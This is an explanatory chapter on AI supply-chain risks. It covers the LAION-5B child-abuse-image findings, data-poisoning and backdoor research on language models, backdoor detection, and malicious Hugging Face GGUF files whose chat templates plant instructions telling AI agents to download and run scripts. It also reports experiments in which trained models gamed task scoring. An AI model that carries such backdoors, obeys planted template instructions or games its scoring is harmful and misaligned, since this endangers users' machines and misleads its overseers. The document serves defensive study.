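Thiel avoided that obstacle by sending the addresses of the entries most likely to be abuse images to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches a picture, computes a perceptual hash and compares it with hashes of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which has legal permission to view such images, then checked the matches. Thiel used the confirmed cases to find similar entries and tested those too. He also used a classifier that can flag images missing from the databases, and a list of exact hashes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child abuse images. The Stanford researchers did not view the pictures. 404 Media reported that they found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008.

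The confirmed images were about one in 5.8 million entries. A random check of 200 photos would almost certainly have exposed the wrong weld labels, but a random check of a million LAION-5B images would have had only about a 16% chance of finding any of the 1,008. Thiel's search worked because it compared pictures with lists of known material and focused on the most likely entries.

He thought the true number was higher because about 30% of the links he tried were dead, and he guessed it was two to five times what he had found. Models trained in 2022 may have used pictures that had gone offline by the time he looked.

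LAION could have caught much of this material during the crawl, when it had every picture. Thiel argued that a child-protection organisation could have helped it filter out all the known images. Matching can miss altered copies, so it might not have caught every one, but most of the confirmed images should have been detectable. LAION had instead used CLIP to compare pictures with terms for unwanted content, and some of those terms were legal concepts that such a model hardly learns.

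Model developers could also have excluded most of the images that Thiel found, because LAION's detector had already tagged them as probably sexual. But Stable Diffusion's developers trained the early models on a broad selection that included tagged material. According to Fortune (2023), Google built its Imagen generator on a LAION dataset but decided in 2022 not to release the generator after an audit found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. This protected Google's users, but the dataset stayed online.

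### Withdrawal and correction

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. It complained that the researchers had known of the findings for weeks or months, but that it had learned of them from a journalist. LAION said it could have acted sooner if it had been told earlier.

LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. The Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation had supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and their addresses, and Thiel had supplied more. LAION compared these lists with the picture hashes it had computed in 2023 as a defence against substitution, and removed 2,236 matching links without anyone having to open them. For a year, LAION could not use its picture hashes to find abuse images because it had no lists of known bad hashes to compare them with.

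LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to material known to its partners, and points out that many of the links were probably dead. The bound is less firm than that, because most of the matching relied on exact hashes, which miss altered copies of known images. Matching against the lists also can't find abuse images that the partner organisations have never seen.

Publishing the correction was risky because anyone with the old table could compare it with the new one. If LAION had deleted only the illegal links, they could have used the comparison to find abuse images. Thiel had worried about this when he considered how to clean the dataset. To avoid it, LAION removed far more than the illegal links. One version of Re-LAION-5B omits about 65 million entries and a stricter one about 176 million, so the illegal links are a tiny part of what was removed. People who hold old copies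 can delete every entry that LAION removed without learning which links were illegal.

### Copies, subsets and models

LAION could correct its own table but not other people's copies, so it urged those people to delete their copies or switch to the new version. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that open datasets are hard to clean when no central authority hosts the data. Pictures that somebody downloaded in 2022 remain on a private disk even if the original website has removed them and LAION has removed its links.

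LAION had also made subsets as separate files, including one of 170 million high-resolution images and another of 120 million images that a program scored as attractive. Removing a link from the parent table does not remove it from these files. On Hugging Face, the user mattmdjaga asked in *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?* whether one such subset had gone through the clean-up. A LAION member replied that they believed a filter had removed as much as possible, but that no filter could catch every example and that they did not think LAION had all of NCMEC's hashes.

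Deleting rows from the dataset does not change a model already trained on it, because the pictures have already influenced the model's weights. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on several LAION subsets and released the weights, which other people then trained further on their own pictures. Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of models based on version 1.5 alone. He recommended that platforms stop distributing the ones without safety measures.

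It is less clear how much the illegal images contributed to what these models can do. Thiel thought the models could also produce abuse images by combining what they had learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult sexual content. A model retrained without the 1,008 confirmed images might therefore still produce abuse images, which is one reason he wanted more drastic changes to datasets than the removal of a few thousand links.

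Nobody could list the affected models. Cesarano and Monperrus use the case to illustrate what they call the traceability gap, which means that people can't list everything an artifact was made from and everything others have made from it. No software connected LAION-5B to the models trained on it. LAION didn't host the pictures, so it had no record of who had downloaded them, and Carlini and colleagues could count downloads only by buying some of the linked websites. Developers often did not disclose their training data. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that disclosure can expose trade secrets or create legal liability, so better software alone wouldn't close the gap.

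A search of signed inventories like AIBoMGen's could have found subsets and derived models only if the inventories had linked each subset to its parent dataset and each derived model to its base. Without those links, recalling them depended on individual decisions. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that an older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had identified as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, stayed easily accessible until the company Runway removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024. The removal came eight months after the Stanford report and did not affect copies that people had already downloaded or the models they had built from them.

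### Later findings in other datasets

CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion entries, had image hashes from the start. It also came with the positions of detected faces, and its download tool blurs those faces by default. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) found credit card and passport numbers in the dataset. They estimated that it included at least 136,000 images of CVs and that the face detector had missed at least 100 million real faces. The curators had reported that the detector found about 91% of faces in a test, but missing the other 9% leaves many faces unblurred across billions of images.

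By the time of the study, people had downloaded CommonPool and related datasets 2.2 million times. The curators intended CommonPool for research, but the licence on its table of links permits commercial use. Hong and colleagues could not tell which commercial models had trained on it.

NudeNet is much smaller than LAION-5B, with about 700,000 images, and researchers use it to build tools that detect nudity. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection announced in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset used for developing AI moderation tools* that nearly 680 of the images were known or suspected abuse images or other harmful pictures of minors. The dataset had been available since June 2019. The centre searched academic papers and found more than 250 that had cited the dataset, used it or used a classifier trained on it. In a sample of 50 projects,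 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier or model. Because the centre relied on publications, its list would omit a company that used the classifier without publishing anything.

Amazon did vet its data before training, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). It compared training data from outside sources with hashes of known abuse images throughout 2025, removed the matches, and sent hundreds of thousands of reports to NCMEC. It had set its matching threshold low to avoid missing anything, and it acknowledged that a high percentage of the reports were false positives.

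This protected Amazon's models, but NCMEC could do little with the reports because Amazon had no details about where the pictures came from. Investigators could not trace the material or ask a website to take it down, and other developers may have collected the same pictures from the same sites. Google and OpenAI also scan their training data and have reported suspected material. Companies other than Amazon sent NCMEC far fewer reports, but those included enough detail to pass on to the police.

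The reports also misled the public. NCMEC's form had a single checkbox marked "Generative AI", which Amazon ticked on about 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* recounts how newspapers and a Senate press release took the total as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material, but the misunderstanding lasted six months. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was redesigning its reporting system, but that companies choose what to put in their reports. Amazon's reports had included neither the pictures nor their hashes.

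## Poisoned training data that passes inspection

LAION and Amazon could search their data for abuse images because lists of known images existed. No such list exists for poisoned text, because an attacker can write new text for each attack. A supplier who calls a text dataset "vetted" must have checked it another way, such as by reading a random sample, running the data through filters, or training a model on it and testing the result. An AI bill of materials can list any of these checks beside the dataset's hash. Researchers have recently tested such checks by poisoning data themselves, so they knew what the checks should find.

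### How many documents an attacker needs

A language model first learns from a huge quantity of web text, in a phase called pretraining. Post-training then uses smaller, more carefully chosen data to turn it into an assistant. Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. That assumption made large models seem hard to poison, because 0.1% of an enormous corpus is more text than most attackers could plant.

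Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by pretraining 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text, as is normal. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus to make the model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

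In the team's smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. In one, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

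These results don't establish that 250 documents could plant every kind of behaviour in every model. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and today's leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

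### Random samples and quality filters

Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and an inspector reads 10,000 chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes even one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 2.5%

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document, an inspector would need to read a sample of about 1.2 million. At a minute each, that is 20,000 hours of reading, or roughly ten years of full-time work. The inspector would also have to recognise the document as poisoned. An AI model could read the sample much faster, but the result would then depend on what that model can recognise and on whether anyone had poisoned the model itself.

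The inspector's report could be statistically correct and still mislead a buyer. An inspector who finds nothing in 10,000 random documents can claim with 95% confidence that less than about 0.03% of the corpus is recognisably poisoned. In a corpus of 100 million, that would still allow 30,000 poisoned documents, 120 times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. A maximum percentage is a sensible standard for ordinary labelling errors, which usually do more damage as their share grows, but a poor one for a backdoor that needs a fixed number of documents. If the corpus grew to a billion documents and still had 250 poisoned ones, a sample of the same size would have only a 0.25% chance of including one.

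Developers also run web text through automatic filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much poisoned text would get past these filters if an attacker posted it in the comment sections of other people's websites. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced the comments in archived pages with their own text. They then ran the pages through the public filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training corpus. These filters check length, repetition, language and writing quality, among other things.

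The filters rejected 94.5% of the pages with poisoned comments and 92.8% of the same kind of pages with their original comments, so they were mostly rejecting pages that had comment sections rather than detecting poison. Only 3.4% of web pages had comments, and the software that extracts text from pages kept about 72% of the planted ones. Multiplying the odds of passing each stage gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of reaching the final corpus. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker who wanted 250 surviving documents would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Their estimate relies on one set of filters, and some websites may block automated comments in ways that an archived page doesn't show.

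### Whether clean post-training removes the poison

A developer might tolerate some poisoned web text, assuming that clean post-training will undo its effects. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using Qwen3-design models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of it poisoned, then used only clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

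The team tried triggers made of ordinary text that would already be on the intended victim's computer, and triggers made of unusual text that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The table gives success rates after all post-training, with 0.1% poison and the more effective of two ways of writing the poisoned documents.

| Model size (parameters) | Trigger already present | Trigger placed by the attacker |
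|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each test prompt and counted a success if at least one run produced the malicious command, so the 92.7% is a share of prompts, not of runs. An agent with an 8% chance of producing the command on each run would score about 93%, since 1 − 0.92^32 ≈ 0.93. The average rate per run could also be much higher, if the agent nearly always obeyed the trigger on some prompts and never on others. The researchers chose this measure because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker would need only one success. The measure is reasonable for judging the danger, but a tester who ran each prompt once would see the behaviour less often.

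The backdoor emerged only during post-training. Success rates were low right after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the chat format that the agents use. The first stage of post-training taught them that format, and the 4-billion-parameter model's score with the trigger already present rose to 92.0%. The score hardly changed in the two later stages, at 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

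The dose was much larger than in the gibberish experiments. In this corpus, 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 documents, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents give an attacker a 92% chance of controlling an agent. The team also did a single training run with 2,500 documents, using the kind of trigger that the attacker has to place, and the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts. That rate could still matter for an agent with thousands of users, but it's far from reliable control.

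Graf and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they poisoned pretraining data to make models favour one company over a competitor, without any trigger. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, 0.1% poison raised the preference by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. A general preference may be easier to remove because it affects many ordinary answers, which ordinary training examples can correct. If a trigger never appears in the clean data, post-training may not correct the behaviour it causes. Neither team tested this explanation.

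Post-training data can also be poisoned. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that some of it comes from public sources, and that attackers could also exploit the feedback developers collect from users. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run malicious code. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes another route, in which the attacker tampers with an agent's environment while the developer records its actions as training data.

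A poisoned checkpoint is an especially difficult case for a recording tool. Suppose a company downloads one and fine-tunes it on data that its own staff wrote and checked. A bill of materials could correctly list the checkpoint's hash, the company's dataset and a thorough review of that dataset. But the backdoor would have come with the checkpoint, and the review would not have covered the data used to train it.

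### Poison that no reader could find

Subliminal learning is harder to detect by inspection than a document that teaches a malicious command, because the training data never mentions the behaviour. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025). For example, they told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal.

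An inspector who read every sequence would find only numbers. The danger also depends on which model trains on them. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in a Qwen model. But it nearly vanished when they trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o. The usual explanation is that teacher and student must start from the same base model. The same file of numbers could therefore change one customer's model but not another's.

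The fine-tuning method may matter too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, which saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In *Homeopathic Learning* (discussed below), a related effect also appeared when researchers trained all the weights, though it disappeared in most of those runs as training continued.

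In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed a similar effect between different model families. They instructed a teacher model to favour a particular person, country or religion while writing short answers to everyday requests, then removed every visible reference to the favourite. Student models from several companies still acquired the preference.

The team then gave the defenders unrealistic advantages. They told an AI judge how the attack worked and what it promoted, and asked it to remove suspicious examples. It flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, depending on the target. None of the team's main filters flagged more than 6%, and they flagged clean data at similar rates. The same kinds of filter had caught every example from an older attack that used a conspicuous trigger word.

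Removing the flagged examples did little to reduce the bias. After training on the data that favoured Catholicism, GPT-4.1 named it in 66% of answers to questions about its favourites when the informed judge had chosen which examples to remove, compared with 64% when the researchers had removed a tenth at random. Having another model reword every answer in the training data lowered the figure to 44%.

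These results may not hold for ordinary purchased datasets, because in the main tests every training example was poisoned and all the answers were short. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern that the filters missed. They found that the poisoned share of the data mattered more than the number of poisoned examples, unlike in the gibberish experiments. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. A developer could therefore weaken the attack by adding clean data.

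### Clean data that activates the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned data that does little on its own but creates a backdoor once a developer mixes it with clean data of the same kind.

In the main demonstration, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers. Every request for these lists included the same user name, which served as the trigger. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the model, Qwen3-8B, on the lists, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question included the trigger name, and never on the control questions.

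Longer training doesn't explain the difference. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. When the team held the dataset at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 59% with about a third poisoned, and was zero when all the lists were clean or all were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. A similar case is a new clerk whose only work is handling one supplier's invoices, and whose manager always wants the replies in German. The clerk can't tell whether the rule is to use German for invoices or for that supplier. Once he sees invoices from other suppliers answered in English, he can work out that the rule depends on the supplier, and he may then write to that supplier in German about anything.

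In the regression, the task (continuing a list of numbers) plays the part of the invoices and the trigger name plays the part of the supplier. Let w_task and w_trigger be the strength with which the model links each of them to German. The two always appear together in the poisoned examples, so the model can fit those examples with any combination that adds up to 1. Training also tends to keep a model close to its starting point. The researchers represent this as *a* imaginary examples with only the task and *c* with only the trigger, none of them in German. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the fit minimises

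n_p(1 − w_task − w_trigger)² + (a + n_c)·w_task² + c·w_trigger²

An ordinary chat question can include the name but not the number task, so only w_trigger affects the answer. Solving for it gives

w_trigger = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

A name is a small part of a request, so linking German to the name takes a bigger change to the model than linking it to the task, and *c* is therefore much larger than *a*. Clarke and colleagues use c = 1,500 and a = 50 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, w_trigger is about 0.03, meaning the model has linked nearly all of the German to the number task. With 5,000 clean examples, w_trigger rises to 0.63, and with 100,000 it rises to 0.76.

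The formula gives the right general shape, but its closeness to the measured 72% is not strong evidence because the researchers chose the constants. The full version also multiplies n_c by a measure of how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones, so completely unrelated data has no effect and w_trigger stays at 0.03. This is consistent with the model producing no German when general instruction data replaced the clean number lists. The formula doesn't explain why a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor without clean data when it had at least 50,000 poisoned examples.

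The team found the same pattern with more worrying behaviour. Their poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the scoring of small tasks under a special prompt that asked it to do so. The clean examples were the original model's honest answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. An AI judge then rated the trained models' answers to open-ended questions. Before training, 4.3% of answers under the special prompt were misaligned, which roughly means they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. Training on the poisoned examples alone raised this to 6.7%. Training on a mixture that was 20% poisoned raised it to 15.7%, while the rate under the ordinary prompt was 4.5%. The post-training figures are the highest rates reached in each run, so a developer who stopped at another point might see a smaller effect.

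Suppose a data supplier tests the poisoned set by training a small model on it. The result, 6.7% against 4.3%, could easily be mistaken for noise. A second supplier tests the clean set and correctly finds nothing wrong. A developer buys both sets, mixes them and trains a model on AIBoMGen. The platform records both hashes correctly, and both suppliers' reports are accurate, but neither supplier had any reason to test the mixture.

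There is no evidence yet that this has happened outside a laboratory. Clarke and colleagues constructed the poisoned data themselves and fine-tuned only two small language models, nearly always with LoRA. A small image classifier behaved similarly, but they did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models. The misalignment rate also depended heavily on the type of clean data. When they replaced the matching honest answers with school mathematics problems, the rate was 6.0%, no higher than with the poison alone. When they used a common collection of general instructions instead, it was 9.7%.

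### Testing the finished model

A developer who can't be sure of the data can test the model instead, but ordinary tests are unlikely to find a backdoor because they rarely include the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Without the trigger, the finished agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of runs.

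Direct questioning worked much better on Draganov and colleagues' models when their preference appeared without a trigger than when it needed one. An AI judge flagged every evaluation of the models with an untriggered preference as suspicious. It also flagged 30% of evaluations of a clean model, so many of its warnings would be false alarms.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. It relies on the tendency of models to memorise some of their training data, including the poison. The scanner works in three steps:

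1. It prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a chat, which can make the model reproduce fragments of the poisoned examples.
2. It searches those fragments for short passages that might be triggers.
3. It tries the passages on the model and ranks them by their effects. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and to make its output unusually predictable.

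The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. On models that had learned to give one fixed response, it detected 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If 1% of models had a backdoor of this type, a model with a clean scan would have about a 0.12% chance of having one.

A positive result is harder to interpret, because 13 clean models are too few to measure the false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would have about a one in four chance of clearing all 13. With that false alarm rate, if 1% of models had backdoors, only about 8% of the flagged models would have one.

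The scanner also works less well on backdoors that have no fixed response. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it reconstructed working triggers in most but not all of six models that had learned to write insecure code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on a backdoor that responded to a topic instead of a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner needs access to the model's weights, so customers who use a model only through an online service can't run it.

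Other methods examine a model's internal activity as it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers, called probes, that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a measure where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The models were laboratory examples, and an attacker who knew about a probe might train a model to evade it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports nearly perfect separation of triggered prompts from normal ones in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers already knew the triggers, which an auditor usually doesn't.

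An attacker may edit the model directly instead of poisoning its training data, and even a perfect review of the data would miss this. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent, and that leading AI agents could identify the abnormal edits.

Hu and colleagues think checking what an agent does is more practical than guaranteeing clean data. Their backdoor had to produce a command before it could do harm. A company can run the agent in an isolated environment, limit its permissions, or require a person to approve risky commands, even if it doesn't suspect that a trigger exists. These controls leave the model poisoned, and they help less when the harmful output is an ordinary-looking answer, such as the wrong bank details in the payments example.

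### Sound for which use?

Some flaws in a dataset don't depend on how it is used. The illegal images in LAION-5B were illegal whether or not a model trained on them, and the wrong weld labels would have been wrong for any model. Poison can also be a flaw of this kind. The gibberish backdoor worked in every size of model that Souly and colleagues tried, so anyone who found those 250 documents would have good reason to remove them, whatever the dataset was for.

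A finding that a dataset has no such flaw doesn't carry over as easily to other uses. The numbers in the subliminal learning experiments changed models related to the teacher but had almost no effect on an unrelated one. Clarke and colleagues' poisoned examples did little until matching clean data was added. Hu and colleagues' backdoor would be much less dangerous in a chatbot that could display the malicious command but not run it. For hidden behaviour of this kind, whether a dataset is sound depends on how it is used, including the base model, the other training data, the training method and the tools available to the finished system.

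Almost any dataset might be harmful in some contrived combination, and nobody could test every combination. A publisher's review is still worth having, because filters can catch cruder attacks completely and every later user benefits. But it can't replace testing the model that a developer builds.

A vetting report would be more informative if it included the base model and the other datasets used in the test, as well as the hash of the dataset under review. Readers could then see more easily when the report no longer applied. If the developer in the earlier example replaced the second supplier's data, the first dataset's hash would still match its report, but nobody would have tested the new mixture.

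## Model files on Hugging Face: scans, signatures and converted copies

Developers who build on someone else's checkpoint often download it from Hugging Face, the largest public hub for AI models. In November 2026 it had about 3.27 million public model repositories, which are folders of files that their owners can change at any time. Many don't include the training data, so a downloader has to judge the model by its page, which shows a name, a model card, scan results and a download count.

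### What a model page shows

A repository's name consists of an account and a title. Only an organisation's administrators can upload files to its account, so the account is good evidence of origin unless someone has stolen a login. The title is much weaker evidence because, as KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) warns, it can include a famous model's name even if that model's developer had nothing to do with the repository. The repository's owner also writes the model card, so the card is only as reliable as the owner.

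The scan results come from several programs. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub runs every file through the virus scanner ClamAV each time the owner changes the repository. The *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI describes a second scan, which looks for known exploits in formats such as pickle and Keras. Files in these formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the model. The *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog describes a third scan, which examines any code it finds in a model file, because such code is not always malicious.

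A file without a badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. If the result is "unsafe", the hub adds a warning to the page and advises the owner to remove the file, but it doesn't necessarily block downloads. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a model that the hub had flagged as unsafe but that anyone could still download.

Hugging Face's download count includes every request for certain files, even requests that ask only for a file's details, according to its *Models Download Stats*. Its *Publisher Analytics* adds that the figures are not deduplicated by user. A company whose test system fetches a model every night could therefore add 30 downloads a month, and an owner could raise the count by requesting the file repeatedly. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that people still treat a high count as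 an informal sign of safety.

### PoisonGPT

An early demonstration showed how little these signals reveal about a model's weights. *PoisonGPT* (2023) describes how Huynh and Hardouin, who worked for Mithril Security, the company behind AICert, altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They used an editing method named ROME to change one fact in the weights. The altered model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but answered other questions normally. They uploaded it to an account named "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that this was not the real EleutherAI but did not reveal that the model was rigged.

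Huynh and Hardouin tested both versions on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found that accuracy differed by 0.1%. They concluded that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. One benchmark is weak evidence for this, especially since ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of moon landings. A history quiz with the right question would have exposed the change, but no quiz can cover every fact an attacker might choose to alter.

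Comparing hashes with EleutherAI's original would have shown that the weights were different, but it wouldn't have proved anything was wrong, because legitimate fine-tuning also changes the weights. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company announced what it had done.

### Five malicious repositories in 3.27 million

The files that researchers found in November 2026 were real attacks, and the harmful parts were outside the weights. All were in GGUF, a format that packs quantised weights and the other components needed to run a model into one file. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 and estimated that about 89.5% of quantised models there used the format.

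*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November. The scan found five malicious repositories from two accounts. The attackers had used two parts of the GGUF file.

A language model reads a single continuous text, so before every reply a small program called the chat template converts the conversation into that form and marks who wrote each message. The template can also add text that the user doesn't see in the chat window, such as descriptions of the tools an agent may use. An attacker can use the same feature to give the model hidden instructions.

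An attacker can also append another file after the weights in a GGUF file without affecting the model. A GGUF file begins with an index that records where each block of weights starts and ends. Programs that run the model read only those ranges, so they ignore anything after the last block.

In two repositories, an account named Mir2k appended a malicious Windows program to each model and wrote a template that made the model's answers include a command to start the program. Loading the model caused no harm unless the user also ran the command. The other three repositories, from an account named timdedid, used only a template. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template inserted a false instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. This worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands.

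The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The report's title counts these downloads as "victims", but Düzgün acknowledges in the text that downloads are not people. Some people may have downloaded a file twice or never run it, and nobody knows how many computers the attacks infected.

The five malicious repositories were about one in 655,000 of the 3.27 million scanned. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that only 226,310 of those scanned used GGUF, which makes the rate among GGUF repositories about one in 45,000. All five offered "uncensored" models, whose safety training someone has supposedly removed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counts more than 6,500 models with such labels in July. If the number was similar in November, the rate among them was roughly one in 1,300.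 A company that downloads only from well-known developers therefore faced much less risk from these attacks than a hobbyist looking for uncensored models.

These rates cover only the kinds of flaw the scan looked for, in files that were online that day. The scan examined templates and file structure, so it would have missed an edit to the weights like PoisonGPT's. It also ran two days after Hugging Face disabled 13 other repositories, some of which contained code for stealing passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that JFrog found no victims in that case.

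### Files that changed after upload

Mir2k uploaded its two models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates and replaced the templates on 26 November. Someone who read the templates on 25 November could have accurately reported that they were clean, but the report would have been out of date by the next evening. The appended program, however, was in both models from the start, so a scanner that checked for extra data after the weights could have caught each model on the day it was uploaded.

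Hugging Face scans after every change, which is a sensible response to this problem if the scanners can recognise the flaw. A downloader can also record the exact version and its hash. A team that had approved one of these models on 25 November and accepted only that hash would have kept out the new template. But the approved version already contained the malicious program, so the team would still have had a copy on its machines.

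The gap between checking a file and using it can be much shorter. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes flaws in a popular Hugging Face library for image generators. The library was meant to refuse unreviewed code from a repository, but it checked the repository in one request and loaded the files in another. In one of the attacks, the repository's owner could insert code during the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two requests. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in May 2026 by moving the check to the step that loads the code.

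### Why the hub's scans raised no alarm

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the five repositories. Fogel and colleagues had found the same weakness in a test earlier that year. They uploaded several models with poisoned templates to Hugging Face, saved an image of one model's page after its scan finished without a warning, and then removed all the models. The scanners worked as designed, checking for known malware, dangerous code in model formats and vulnerable program files, but a chat template is ordinary text with ordinary template commands.

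Standard tests of the model would probably have missed the poison too. Fogel and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality across 18 models when the trigger was absent. When one of their triggers was present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%.

The virus scan may have missed the appended program simply because the file was too large. Hugging Face and Cisco, which supplies the scanning engine, both say that every file is scanned. But KIberblick cites other Hugging Face documentation that limits virus scans to files under 2 GB. A user asked about this limit on the hub's forum, in a thread titled *ClamAV*, after discovering that ClamAV couldn't scan larger files. If the limit still applies, the scan skips many of the hub's most useful models. The most downloaded of the five malicious repositories offered a model with nine billion parameters, which would take up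 about 4.5 GB even at four bits per weight.

Templates are much easier to vet than weights because a person can read them. Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates among all the GGUF files on the hub in April 2026. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 520 hours, or three months of full-time work. They would need to read carefully, because a backdoor can take up fewer than ten lines in a template of several hundred.

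A downloader can also compare a file's template with the one the model's original developer published. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that an attacker can make the hub display a clean template while the download contains a different one, so the comparison has to use the downloaded file. It will also flag legitimate changes, such as the instructions or safety rules that organisations often add to templates.

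Fogel and colleagues propose that hubs automatically search for templates that check the user's message for particular words and insert an instruction. This search would have caught their own poisoned files, though they acknowledge that an attacker who expected it could disguise the template. False alarms would matter more than usual because malicious files are so rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean repository in a thousand would raise about 3,270 false alarms across the whole hub, compared with five real cases. Among GGUF repositories alone, it would raise about 226, which a small team could check by hand.

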